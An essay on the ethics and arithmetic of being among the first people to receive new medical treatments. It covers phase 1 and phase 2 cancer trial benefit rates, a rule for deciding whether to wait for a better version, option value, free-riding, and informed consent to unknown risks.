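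A drug's odds of being approved are much better than a phase 1 patient's odds of benefiting from it. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* followed 120 cancer drugs, and the FDA approved 13 of them (10.8%) within eight years. But a phase 1 patient who takes one of those 13 drugs may have a cancer it doesn't treat or receive the wrong dose. Many phase 1 patients receive doses too low to have any biological effect, as Simon, Freidlin and colleagues pointed out in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*.

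By phase 2, researchers have chosen a dose they expect to be active. *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments* (Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 400 trials that began between 2012 and 2015. The sample included the later part of some phase 1 trials, in which doctors give the chosen dose to more patients. Of 25,002 participants, 4,045 (16.2%) received a treatment that the FDA approved within seven and a half years. To count, the treatment had to match the approval in drug, dose, cancer type and any biomarker (a measurable trait, such as a mutation, that doctors use to select patients). Because the sample was limited, the true figure could plausibly be between about 10% and 23%.

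About 38% of participants received a drug that gained approval for some use, but only 20% received one approved for their own type of cancer. Also requiring the right dose and biomarker lowered the figure only slightly further, to 16.2%.

The method includes control-group patients in the total but does not count them as having received a new treatment. Excluding them would raise the figure to 19%. When Ouimet and colleagues counted only approved drugs that score well on a European scale of clinical benefit, the proportion fell to 9.3%.

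Nobody has counted the therapeutic proportion for phase 3 in the same way. In The ASCO Post's *Participation in Early Trials May Provide Some Patients With Access*, Kimmelman guesses that the odds are "probably more like one in three". His paper with Ouimet suggests about 50%, on the grounds that a phase 3 trial is ethical only if experts are unsure which treatment is better, so the new one should prove better about half the time. The two figures may differ partly because of how participants are counted. If half the participants are in the control group and the new treatment proves better half the time, only a quarter of all participants receive a new treatment that proves better.

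### What 1,000 participants could expect

The table converts these proportions into expected numbers for 1,000 cancer patients at each phase. The last column is based on Ouimet's remark to The ASCO Post that many approved cancer drugs meaningfully benefit only 10% to 50% of patients.

| Phase | Receive a treatment later approved for their cancer | Same, including guideline recommendations | Benefit meaningfully from a later-approved treatment |
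|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | 162 | 194 | 16 to 81 |
| 3 | About 330 (Kimmelman's guess) | No estimate | 33 to 165 |

For phase 2, Ouimet and colleagues made their own rough estimate that doctors would have to treat 20 to 60 participants for one to benefit. That means 17 to 50 of every 1,000 participants would benefit, which is within the range in the table.

At the NCI's death rate, phase 1 treatment would kill about 7 of the 1,000, more than the 1 to 6 expected to benefit from a drug that is later approved. This comparison is rough because the deaths and approvals come from different sets of trials, and it leaves out anyone who benefited from a drug that was never approved. Serious harm short of death is more common. Zhang and colleagues cite published rates of 10% to 19%, or 100 to 190 of the 1,000. Among 1,000 healthy volunteers, about 3 would have a serious adverse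 event from any cause.

A cancer patient's odds of receiving a useful drug are about thirteen times higher in a phase 2 trial than in a phase 1 trial. The size of the jump surprised Kimmelman, who told Healio that he would have predicted phase 2 odds of 1 in 10 or 1 in 15 (*1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies*). He takes it as a sign that phase 1 trials are good at weeding out drugs that are unsafe or don't work. If he is right, phase 2 patients have better odds largely because earlier patients took the drugs that failed.

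Some of the jump may have other causes. The phase 2 trials began several years later, when cancer drugs had improved, and the sample left out trials that tested only conventional chemotherapy. These differences are unlikely to explain most of the thirteenfold gap.

### How often new treatments beat old ones

Even in large randomised trials, only slightly more than half of new treatments do better than the established ones, and few do much better. This finding comes from *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012), which combined the results of 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. On average, the death rate was about 5% lower, in relative terms, among patients who received the new treatment. For every 100 deaths in the comparison group, about 95 would occur over the same period in an equally large group on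 the new treatment.

The review covered only groups of trials that researchers identified at the start and followed whether or not anyone published the results. Leaving out unpublished failures could have made new treatments look better than they were. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

All 743 trials had public funding, however, and they made up less than 1% of all randomised trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of published trials, in which new treatments did better in 56% of trials with government or non-profit sponsors and in 74% of trials with commercial ones. Companies may compare their drugs with weaker alternatives, leave more failures unpublished or pick more promising drugs to test, and only the last of these would make a participant better off.

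The survival advantage of experimental drugs seems to appear only in the later trials. Ouimet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in solid tumours. In phase 3, patients assigned to the experimental drug had a death rate 12% lower than the control group's. In phase 2, there was no detectable difference in survival between the groups.

### Is a phase 1 trial a treatment?

Many oncologists think a phase 1 trial can serve as treatment. In 2014, the American Society of Clinical Oncology declared phase 1 trials a viable treatment option for people with advanced cancer, according to McGill University. The society argued in its policy statement that these trials offer more potential benefit than they used to because of biomarker tests and drugs aimed at particular molecules, The ASCO Post reported. *Phase I trials as valid therapeutic options for patients with cancer* (Adashek,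 LoRusso and colleagues, 2019) takes the same position. Takebe told Reynolds that doctors hesitate to refer patients because they still have the old response rates of 4% to 5% in mind. She thinks people who have run out of standard treatments should at least hear about phase 1 trials.

Kimmelman disagrees. He argues that as long as doctors don't know how to use a drug, or whether it works even when they use it well, presenting a trial of it as a treatment option betrays the spirit of evidence-based medicine. It also hides the sacrifice patients are making for medical progress. "We're asking patients to do us a favor," he told Healio. He thinks the scientific value of the trial is what justifies the risk.

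Whether a trial drug counts as treatment or research affects how ethics committees judge the trial. If it counts as treatment, the patient's possible benefit can help justify the risk, even when the study is unlikely to produce much knowledge. If it counts as research, the investigators need a strong scientific reason for the trial, should expose as few patients as possible, and must explain that direct benefit is unlikely. This explanation is more important because patients tend to overestimate their chances of benefiting.

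The two sides also use different measures, which give opposite results for drug combinations. In the NCI trials, patients on combinations were more than four times as likely to respond as patients on a single drug. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, patients on combinations were about a tenth as likely to receive a treatment that the FDA later approved. One plausible explanation is that many combinations include an older drug that already shrinks tumours, so patients may respond even if the new drug adds nothing.

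In an invented example, a woman with ovarian cancer receives standard chemotherapy plus an experimental drug, and her tumour shrinks by half, which counts as a response in the trial. Two years later, a larger trial finds that chemotherapy alone works just as well, and the company abandons the drug. She benefited from her treatment but not from going first, since she could have had the same chemotherapy elsewhere. Without a control group, the first trial's response rate could not show whether the drug added anything to the chemotherapy.

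Response is also a limited measure of benefit because it is only weakly related to how long patients live and doesn't account for how ill the drug makes them. Some oncologists add to the count patients whose tumours merely stop growing, which raises the NCI's figure for 2013–19 from 18% to 62%. But some cancers grow slowly enough to look stable for a few months without treatment.

As a measure of benefit, approval leaves out patients who did well on a drug that failed overall or that a company dropped for commercial reasons. It can also miss drugs that take a long time to be approved, although the phase 2 figure rose only to 17.5% when Ouimet and colleagues looked at trials with at least nine and a half years of follow-up. Approval also includes drugs that hardly help. Of the 13 approved drugs in the group of 120, only 3 were of substantial value on a scale that oncologists use.

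Neither measure captures the size of the largest gains. Kimmelman told Healio that many patients join trials in the hope of "winning the lottery", meaning getting a drug like imatinib, which can extend survival by 20 years. He wants to measure how often this happens. If the odds were 1 in 200 (an invented figure), the chance would add about five weeks to average survival. A patient with only a few months left might reasonably accept considerable risk for that.

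Kimmelman has the better case for the first trials of a single new drug. Only about 1 in 20 patients responded in first-in-human trials, and some of those responses would not have extended life. The oncologists' case is much better for later phase 1 trials, in which doctors already know a reasonable dose and choose patients by biomarker. OncLive describes a programme in which patients whose tumours had the drug's target lived longer and responded almost three times as often as unmatched patients, 5% of whom responded. The programme did not randomise patients, though, and tumours with a known target may differ in other ways.

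Zhang and colleagues also found that patients in biomarker trials were about four and a half times as likely as other phase 1 patients to receive a drug that won approval. But the average chance was 1.2%, so the chance in biomarker trials cannot have been much above 5%. It may be reasonable for a patient with no alternatives to take that chance, but calling it "treatment" makes it sound more promising than it is.

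### Surgery, gene therapy and implants

These figures may not apply to transplants, gene therapies and implants, or even to drugs for diseases other than cancer. Ouimet and colleagues cite estimates that 7% to 11% of cancer drugs entering phase 2 eventually win approval, compared with 16% to 21% across all diseases, so patients with other conditions may have better odds.

Surgery is usually more dangerous than a drug for the first patients, because researchers can begin a drug trial with a tiny dose, but the first person to receive a transplanted heart has to undergo the whole operation. The outcome of an operation also depends on the surgeon's skill, so the odds can improve with practice even if the technique stays the same. No US agency approves operations, so nobody could calculate a therapeutic proportion for them as the McGill researchers did for drugs.

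The NCI data include only 132 patients who received gene or cell therapy, about 1% of the total. None of them died from the treatment, but a group that small would still have about a 7% chance of no deaths if the true risk were 2%. They also had cancer, so their results are weak evidence about the risk of giving a large dose of virus to a child with an inherited disease. Some harms, such as the leukaemias in the SCID-X1 trials, would appear only after a short trial had ended.

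The benefits may also be greater. When researchers know which single faulty gene causes a disease, they have a better idea of what a treatment must do than they do with most cancers. The first boys treated for SCID-X1 had a far higher success rate than any in the cancer figures, but that rate is not a sensible estimate for the next gene therapy.

The main problem with implants is that approval is weak evidence of how long the benefit will last. Because the FDA approved the Argus II, the therapeutic proportion would count everyone who received the approved version in its main trial as a success, even those whose implants later failed. There are hardly any BCI results to pool. BrainGate's safety study covered 14 people, fewer than the median of 24 patients per NCI cancer trial.

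## When is it better to go first than to wait?

Whether someone should take a new treatment now or wait for a better version depends mainly on how long they are likely to live without it, how often it works today, how fast it is improving, and whether they can reverse it or try again if it fails. A dying person with no alternative should usually take it now, and a stable person should usually wait. For people between these extremes, simple arithmetic can give a rough answer.

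### Why later users do better

A new drug or operation works only if doctors know how to use it. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, uses the term "intervention ensemble" for everything they need to get right, including the dose, timing, delivery method, choice of patients, supporting drugs and side effects to watch for. When human testing starts, researchers know few of these, and they may not know which ones matter.

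When people with hepatitis C took the drug telaprevir alone, the amount of virus in their blood fell, but it soon rebounded in most of them. A later trial added two standard drugs, and the effect lasted. Surgeons who implanted fetal cells in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease had trouble even deciding how wide a tube to use. A wide tube damaged the brain where the cells were supposed to grow, while a narrow one required breaking the tissue into single cells, which could kill them.

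Researchers also have to find out where a treatment stops working. If a drug protects the brain after a stroke, doctors need to know how many hours later they can still give it, and they can learn this only by treating some patients too late. Kimmelman concludes that even well-designed early trials will usually give some participants too little or too much of a treatment.

Results can improve much as doctors learn. The arterial switch is an operation for babies with transposition of the great arteries, in which the heart's two main arteries are attached the wrong way round. At a hospital in Vilnius, 6 of the first 24 babies survived. In the next decade 47 of 56 did, and in the one after that 42 of 44, according to *Interventions after Arterial Switch*. Some of the improvement probably came from Lithuania's recovery after independence, which made the whole health system better. But *Early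 and Late Outcomes after Arterial Switch Operation* cites another centre where the death rate fell from as high as 60% to as low as 4%.

Most babies with this condition die in infancy without surgery, so the first 24 could not have waited ten years for better odds. Some might have done better at a more experienced hospital, if their parents could have reached one. Patients who need an operation can sometimes improve their odds by travelling to such a hospital instead of waiting.

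### A simple rule

Let u be the chance that a person survives a year without the treatment, s(0) the treatment's success rate today, and s(t) its success rate in t years. Someone who waits has to survive t years and then have a successful treatment, so waiting gives the better chance of success if:

uᵗ × s(t) > s(0)

In the Stanford heart transplant series, one-year survival rose from 22% for patients operated on in 1968 to 62% for those operated on in 1974. If u is a patient's chance of surviving each year of the wait, waiting six years would have been better only if u⁶ × 0.62 was greater than 0.22, which requires u to be above about 0.84. A patient with a lower chance should have gone ahead in 1968.

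The table shows the chance of success for people with different outlooks, compared with 22% for going at once. The last column shows the chance if the same improvement took one year instead of six.

| Yearly survival without treatment | Chance of living six years | Chance of success after waiting six years | Chance of success after waiting one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 3% |
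| 50% | 2% | 1% | 31% |
| 70% | 12% | 7% | 43% |
| 84% | 35% | 22% | 52% |
| 90% | 53% | 33% | 56% |
| 98% | 89% | 55% | 61% |

Actual transplant candidates belonged in the top row of the table. *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* (Hunt, Rider and colleagues, 1976) reported on 40 people whom Stanford had selected for a transplant but for whom no donor became available. In less than six months, 38 of them died. That may overstate the danger somewhat, for the reason the statistician Mitchell Gail gave, but at that death rate waiting would have been the better choice only if the whole improvement had arrived within about nine weeks.

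If the improvement took one year, the threshold for u would fall from 0.84 to about 0.35. Someone with a 50% chance of surviving each year should go now if progress takes six years, but should wait if it takes one. Faster progress therefore makes waiting better for more people. AI could do this by speeding up the design of drugs and devices.

Faster design can only help so much, though. One-year survival takes a year to measure, and the leukaemias in the SCID-X1 gene therapy trials took even longer to appear. If a new version arrives every few months, each may be better than the last, but nobody will have measured its late harms.

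Rapid progress also makes it hard to decide when to stop waiting, because next year's version will always look better than this year's. Waiting one more year improves a person's overall odds if the success rate grows by a factor of more than 1/u, where u is their chance of surviving the year. If that chance is 98%, an improvement from 60% to 62% is enough, but one from 95% to 96% is not. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so even a healthy person eventually gains nothing more by waiting.

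### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only successful treatments, so it ignores the years a person lives while waiting. Suppose a woman has a 70% chance of surviving each year and faces the Stanford odds. A successful operation would give her ten more years, and a failed one would kill her at once. Under the rule, she should have the operation now, because her chance of success is 22% now and 7% if she waits six years. But having it now gives her an average of only 2.2 years. If she waits, she can expect about 2.5 years before the operation and 0.7 after it, or 3.2 in total. If she never had the operation, she would live 2.8 years on average, so having it now would shorten her life expectancy.

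The rule works best for people like the Stanford patients, who risked losing only weeks or months of life. Anyone with longer to live should first check that the treatment is better than going untreated.

Quality of life can reverse the answer again. If the woman's illness makes a year of waiting worth only half as much to her as a year after a successful operation, waiting is worth about 2.0 good years, and having the operation now is slightly better at 2.2. She might reasonably make either choice, depending on how bad her life is.

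The future success rate is also a guess. In 1970, when most hospitals had stopped transplanting hearts, a patient could not have known that one-year survival at Stanford would reach 62% four years later. Part of that rise came from choosing healthier patients, which would not have helped an individual patient who waited. If that patient's own odds had risen only to 45% (an invented figure), the threshold for u would have been 0.89 instead of 0.84.

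Some patients can still be treated successfully after a first treatment fails. Tim Andrews went back to dialysis when his pig kidney failed, and then received a human one. If doctors could rescue 30% of the people whose treatment failed, whether they went early or late, the chance of eventual success under the Stanford figures would rise to 45% for those who went at once and 73% for those who waited. The threshold for u would rise to 0.92. The possibility of rescue makes going first more attractive because early treatments fail more often.

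### Option value

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the treatment never improves, because a person who waits can still say no. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of investment on this idea, stressing that companies usually can't undo their investments and always face some uncertainty about the future.

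*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now earns an expected profit of $300 in today's money. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386, or $86 more. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build immediately, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

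An ordinary comparison of benefits and costs misses this, as *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already pointed out.

Suppose a new therapy for a stable disease is equally likely to add ten healthy years or take away six. Taking it now adds two years on average. In a year, a trial will show whether it helps or harms. A patient who waits for the result loses one of the ten years if the therapy helps, but can refuse it if it harms. Waiting therefore adds 4.5 years on average, even though the therapy itself is no better than before.

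The result depends on the harm being permanent. If the patient could stop a bad therapy after losing only one year, taking it now would also be worth 4.5 years, and she would have no reason to wait. Option value is therefore small for a device that surgeons can safely remove and large for a gene therapy. British guidance for haemophilia doctors, *UKHCDO gene therapy taskforce*, currently treats gene therapy as something a patient can have only once, because of the antibodies it provokes.

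The option to wait also has no value if there is no time to use it. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay or delay is costly. David Bennett's pig heart transplant was about as irreversible as a treatment can be, but he would not have lived long enough to learn from another patient's operation.

### Applying the rule

People with a mild or well-controlled genetic disease, as Jesse Gelsinger had, have the strongest reasons to wait. They are likely to survive until a better treatment arrives, and gene therapy could leave them permanently worse off.

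Many patients seem to reason this way without any formula. Eskes, Beishuizen and colleagues (2022), in *Patients’ view on gene therapy development for lysosomal storage disorders*, spoke to 39 Dutch patients and parents about three inherited diseases. People with type 1 Gaucher disease, who already had an effective treatment, were the most reluctant to try gene therapy. Opinions varied among people with Fabry disease, whose treatment works less well. One of them felt healthy on regular infusions and said, "I prefer to wait for a little while longer." Another, who had seen how ill the disease made a parent, was more willing. Parents of young children with MPS III, which damages the brain and has no approved treatment, would accept brain surgery and unknown side effects.

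In *Ethical aspects of hemophilia gene therapy*, Baas, Meijer and colleagues (2023) found similar caution about gene therapy for haemophilia, which stops blood from clotting properly. Some interviewees were sure that better therapies would come and preferred to wait for one.

The benefit of Roctavian, a gene therapy for haemophilia A, faded for some of its first users, but they could return to regular preventive treatment, and a few years without it may have been worth having. Four participants in the first trial went back between the fourth and seventh years, according to *Final Analysis of the Phase 1/2 Trial of Valoctocogene Roxaparvovec*. Others put off going back even when their bleeding or clotting levels would normally have called for it, perhaps because they liked living without regular treatment.

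People who waited to take Roctavian have lost the chance. Its maker, BioMarin (2026), announced in February 2026 that it had failed to find a buyer for the product and was withdrawing it for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. BioPharma Dive reports sales of only $3.5 million in 2023 and $26 million in 2024, and attributes the low sales to the high price, the complexity of treatment and doubts about how long the benefit would last. In the rule, s(t) can drop to zero if a company stops selling the treatment. Most people with haemophilia A lost little because other treatments were improving, but patients without such alternatives might lose a great deal.

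Someone with stable paralysis can also expect to live long enough to get a better device, so on survival alone they should wait. But waiting means living without the independence that a brain-computer interface might give them, so quality of life matters much more here than the risk of dying. The case for going early is strongest when a device is already useful at home and surgeons can later remove or replace it, because its user might still be able to get the next version. Casey Harrell's implant is useful at home, unlike Matt Nagle's.

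Waiting may be the wrong choice for a person with a new spinal injury if the treatment is meant to repair the damage. The company Geron drew criticism for testing embryo-derived cells on recently injured patients, who had a small chance of recovering on their own and might have lost it through side effects. Others defended the choice because these patients were more likely to benefit. Kimmelman suggests that Geron could have started with people injured long before, to settle basic questions about safety and delivery. But by the time those answers arrive, a recently injured patient who waited will have an old injury, and may be less likely to benefit even if the treatment has improved.

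Healthy people have the least reason to hurry. A healthy 30-year-old has roughly a 99.9% chance of surviving the next year, so a relative improvement of just 1% in a treatment's success rate over six years would justify waiting. About one in 20 80-year-olds dies each year, so for someone that age who wants a treatment to slow ageing, the success rate would have to rise by more than a third in six years to make waiting worthwhile. Some people hope to avoid this trade-off by having their brains preserved after death, which would let them wait indefinitely if it worked.

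### If everyone waits, nobody learns

All these calculations assume that the treatment will improve while a person waits, which usually requires other people to take it. In an invented example, a new therapy could help 1,000 people with a stable disease, but doctors must treat 20 of them to learn how to use it. The 20 lose an average of half a year of healthy life each, and the other 980 then gain a year each. The group gains 970 years in total, but every member would prefer to be among the 980, and if they all wait for others to go first, nobody gains anything.

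Economists model this problem as a gambler choosing between two slot machines, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. Playing the unfamiliar machine may cost the gambler money, but it provides information about the odds. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to many gamblers who can watch one another play. Each has a reason to hold back, because they can learn from the others' losses without risking their own money. But a player may experiment sooner if the results are likely to prompt others to experiment, because that will produce more information. A patient group might help launch a first trial for the same reason.

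This encouragement does not solve the problem. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a version in which the unknown machine may pay out after a random delay. When players based their choices only on their current beliefs, they always experimented too little. In some solutions, they alternated between experimenting and watching. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of related research, likewise concludes that people who can choose when to act may delay too long, because acting early helps others who do nothing in return.

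In practice, people differ enough that some go first anyway. In December 2020, the health research organisation KFF (2020) asked Americans about the new Covid-19 vaccines. 39% wanted to see how the vaccine worked for other people, while 34% wanted it as soon as possible. The cautious group could learn from the eager one. With new medical treatments, very sick patients often go first because that is the best choice for them whatever anyone else does.

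Relying on desperate patients to go first works less well for mild diseases, stable disabilities and enhancement, where nobody is desperate. Doctors can sometimes start with sicker patients, but what they learn may not carry over to healthier ones, so someone who would do better by waiting may still have to go first.

### Altruism, pay and guaranteed care

Many people are willing to go first to help others. Fabry patients told Eskes and colleagues that they would join trials to help future generations even if they did not benefit themselves. For *The experiences of people with haemophilia and their families of gene therapy*, Fletcher, Jenner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people who had received gene therapy in trials. The participants were glad to have taken part, partly because it would give other people with haemophilia more options, but they also said they had felt unprepared.

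Relying on altruism puts the burden on the most generous or trusting people. Some of the people Baas and colleagues interviewed worried that patients might join a trial simply because their own doctor suggested it. People who have volunteered before can also become less willing to do so again. Most of the Gaucher patients had already taken part in trials, and they felt it was now the younger generation's turn. That seems fair, and it resembles the turn-taking in the economists' models, but nobody can make the younger patients take their turn.

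Paying people to go first is the most direct answer to free-riding. In the example of 1,000 patients, the 980 who benefit could compensate the 20 very generously and still be better off. Payment is also a way to recognise that the first users are helping everyone else. The usual objection is that money attracts people who need it, so the risks would fall mostly on the poor. Keeping payments low doesn't solve that problem, because the poorest volunteers may still accept and would then take the same risk for less money. A better objection is that high pay gives volunteers a reason to hide health problems, which endangers them and spoils the data. Pay also can't compensate volunteers for their own early deaths.

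Guaranteed later care reduces the risk of going first. A company could promise to treat any injury, maintain an implant for life and offer its first users the improved version when it arrives. In the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance of rescue after a failure, so going first would make sense for more people. BioMarin has committed to supporting people who have already received Roctavian, even though it no longer sells it.

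A promise of future care can fail if whoever makes it runs out of money, as users of Second Sight's Argus II found out. Setting money aside before the first operation would be safer, but it would make early trials more expensive and might stop small companies from running them. Guaranteed care would help people with implants most. It would help gene therapy recipients least, because they may be unable to have the improved version at all.

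## Can a person give informed consent to unknown risks?

The first recipient of a new medical technology has no success rate to use in deciding whether to wait. They can still give informed consent if they understand that nobody knows the odds and are willing to accept the worst outcome. People make similar choices outside medicine, such as putting their savings into a friend's new business. But many trial participants don't meet this standard, often because they mistake the trial for treatment or expect the bad outcomes to happen to someone else.

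### The four parts of consent

For consent to be valid, a person must have the relevant information, understand it, choose voluntarily and have the mental capacity to decide.

The most obvious problem with consent in first use is missing information. Doctors sometimes know that a harm is possible but not how likely it is, as with liver damage in the Gelsinger trial, and a consent form can say so. Other harms are unforeseen. Capsida's original monkey tests showed no sign of the brain swelling that killed the first child to receive CAP-002, so a form could only have warned her parents that something unexpected might kill her. A vague warning is still information, and an adult who takes it seriously can consent to the risk. Consent fails when researchers withhold what they know, such as the monkey deaths missing from Gelsinger's form.

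Vague warnings are easy to ignore. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* (Fisher, McManus and colleagues, 2018) quotes a man who had joined seven trials. He laughed that the forms even list death as a side effect, and he didn't think it would happen to him. If every form mentions death, the warning can't help readers tell a routine study from a dangerous one.

Many first recipients are very ill, so their capacity to consent is often in doubt. Delirium, sedatives and the illness itself can impair judgement, but don't always. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes how doctors may ask a relative to decide for a patient who could have decided alone, or accept the signature of a patient who could not. In *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Spillman and Sade (2025) write that people who have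 trouble communicating may ask fewer questions before getting a brain implant, and that the device might alter their capacity to make later decisions about it.

### Mistaking a trial for treatment

In ordinary care, a doctor chooses the drug and dose that seem best for the patient. In a trial, the treatment may be assigned at random and the dose may be set by a fixed schedule. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients who had missed this difference, and in 1982 they named the mistake "therapeutic misconception" (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*).

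In 1987, Appelbaum's team reported on 88 people in psychiatric studies. Sixty percent didn't know that chance would decide their treatment, 50% thought doctors would adjust their dose to their needs, and 44% didn't realise they might receive a placebo. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* describes one participant, a 25-year-old college graduate, who correctly explained the study's three groups and random assignment. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she said, "I hope it isn't by chance." She could define "random" but concluded that her study didn't assign treatments that way.

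The problem extends beyond psychiatric patients. Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, recruited 220 people from trials at four US medical centres. Interviews found the misconception in 101 of them, or 50.5%, which implies usable results from about 200 people. The most common type, found in 35%, was a mistaken belief about benefit, such as thinking that a researcher's most important task is to help the participants. The researchers also tested a quicker ten-question screening test. It identified 72% of the people with the misconception but also flagged 39% of those who understood their trial, so it can't replace a conversation.

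Most first-in-human trials of gene therapies and implants don't assign treatment at random, so participants can't make some of these mistakes. They can still make the mistake about dosing, because in a trial that raises the dose step by step, as Gelsinger's did, a participant's dose depends largely on when they join.

Researchers can reduce the misconception. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 154 people to an ordinary consent process or one that began with a video explaining how research differs from care. On a scale from 10 to 50, the misconception score averaged 26.4 with the video and 30.9 without it, according to Psychiatric News. The two groups were about equally willing to join, but the trials were hypothetical, and a study this small could have missed a modest drop in willingness. Researchers could also stop giving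 trials names like MIRACL and use the word "experiment", which Appelbaum says they tend to avoid.

### Unrealistic optimism

A patient can understand what a trial is for and still expect to do better than the other participants. *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 72 cancer patients around New York, who compared their own prospects with those of other people in their trial. As a group, they rated themselves more likely than the others to have their cancer controlled and to gain some health benefit, and less likely to suffer a health problem from the drugs. If everyone had judged accurately, the optimistic and pessimistic ratings would have roughly cancelled out.

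The Hastings Center's *Unrealistic Optimism Appears Common in Early Cancer Trials* (2011) reports that 72% of these patients knew the trial's purpose was to gain knowledge that might help future patients, and that it would not necessarily help the participants themselves. Those who understood this were not clearly less optimistic. An explanation like the 2017 video might therefore correct the misconception without reducing the optimism.

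Ethicists disagree about how much patients' misunderstanding and optimism matter. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's view that confusing research with care is always a problem, while misjudging the odds matters only if the error is large or affects something important to that person. For example, a violinist who underestimates the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips has made a serious mistake. Other scholars, cited in *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, think optimism does little harm unless it leads people into choices that conflict with their own values. But false hope can also distort a patient's other plans, such as how to spend their last few months.

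Markman (2008), in *Further evidence of clinical benefit*, objected that critics who thought phase 1 patients were too hopeful relied on outdated response rates. For the first recipient of a treatment there is no response rate, so nobody can prove that the person's hope is excessive. A doctor can still ask whether the person would go ahead if the treatment was likely to fail. Someone who says yes is not consenting because of optimism.

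### A dying patient with no alternative

*A study of motivations and expectations of patients* reports that patients at one phase 1 cancer clinic were motivated most by the chance of shrinking their tumours and the lack of other treatments. About half also gave weight to the referring doctor's recommendation. Spillman and Sade argue that desperation makes candidates for pig organ transplants vulnerable, and that review boards should give these trials extra scrutiny.

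Having no good alternative doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. A person with appendicitis has no good alternative to treatment, but few people would call their consent invalid. A doctor who offers treatment adds to the options that the disease has narrowed. David Bennett seems to have understood his position well when he called his pig heart transplant "a shot in the dark."

The main danger is that a desperate person is easy to mislead. The offer may sound better than it is, or the doctor may leave out the option of comfortable care at home. Someone outside the surgical team should explain that option. A dying person still has something to lose, as Barney Clark's 112 difficult days on an artificial heart showed.

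### Parents deciding for a child

An adult can accept a risk purely to help other people, as Gelsinger did. Parents can't make that sacrifice on a young child's behalf, so their permission has to rest mainly on what the child might gain. US rules generally allow children into trials with more than slightly raised risk only if the trial offers a prospect of direct benefit. This protects children, but it also gives researchers a reason to present a first dose as more promising than the evidence supports.

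Kendra Riley, who took her daughter abroad for treatment, thinks no family should have to go to another continent for a chance to save a child's life. In *We saved our daughter overseas* (2026), she calls on Congress to make such treatment available at home. Her argument is strongest when a child will die or suffer lasting damage before anyone can learn more, as might have happened to KJ Muldoon.

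It is much weaker for a child like Mei, whose condition was not normally fatal. Parents who have invested as much in a treatment as hers did will struggle to turn it down. An independent board should be able to refuse on their behalf, and should be most willing to do so when the child could safely wait.

### A paid volunteer

Fisher and colleagues interviewed 178 healthy volunteers at seven US clinics in 2013. Between them, the volunteers had joined 1,948 phase 1 trials, with a median of five each. The researchers judged that 118 saw these trials as medium risk or higher and only 20 saw them as low risk, but couldn't classify the other 40. Yet 97 of the 178 felt personally safe, while 57 felt vulnerable.

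Sixty-two people felt safe even though they rated the trials as medium or high risk. Of these, 46 believed they could pick out the safe studies. Some volunteers thought they could remove the danger by flushing the drug out of their bodies or eating well. One woman felt reassured after meeting a man who had been joining trials for 15 years and still looked normal. But volunteers who have been badly hurt don't come back to the clinic, so she could not have met them there.

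Most of these volunteers were right that serious harm was unlikely, as Pfizer's record shows. But they believed this for poor reasons, which would reassure them just as much before an unusually dangerous first-in-human trial.

Financial need can weaken consent even when people are well informed. About 46% of the volunteers had household incomes below $25,000. The two who rated the risk as extremely high said economic desperation had pushed them into trials they were deeply uncomfortable with. They may have overestimated the danger, but more accurate information would not have relieved their need for money, which made their consent barely voluntary.

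### A person who cannot withdraw

The Nuremberg Code, a set of research principles written after the trial of Nazi doctors, holds that a participant should be "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" if continuing seems impossible. This right protects people who misjudged a trial when they consented, because they can leave. But someone who has received a gene therapy can skip appointments and still can't stop the treatment, and a person with a transplanted heart can't survive its removal without a replacement. When withdrawal is impossible, the first decision needs more care, with more time to think and a second conversation on another day.

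Spillman and Sade describe US rules that require lifelong infection screening for recipients of animal organs and storage of their samples for at least 50 years. Doctors must also monitor the recipient's close contacts, because a pig virus could spread to them. In effect, the recipient gives up the right to leave the study, and nobody has worked out how to enforce this except through quarantine law. It's also unclear whether the recipient's husband or wife should have to agree before the transplant.

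Spillman and Sade propose "Ulysses contracts", named after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song. Psychiatric patients sometimes use them to authorise treatment in advance, in case they refuse it when ill. Under the proposal, a person receiving a pig organ would agree irrevocably to lifelong monitoring. A person receiving a brain implant would agree to have it removed when the trial's plan requires.

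Advance agreements made by psychiatric patients are a poor model for implants. Such an agreement binds a psychiatric patient when their judgement will probably be worse, but it would bind an implant user after they had learned far more by living with the device. Rita Leggett could not have known before her operation that her seizure-warning implant would come to feel like part of her, so a contract signed then would have held her to the less informed of her two decisions.

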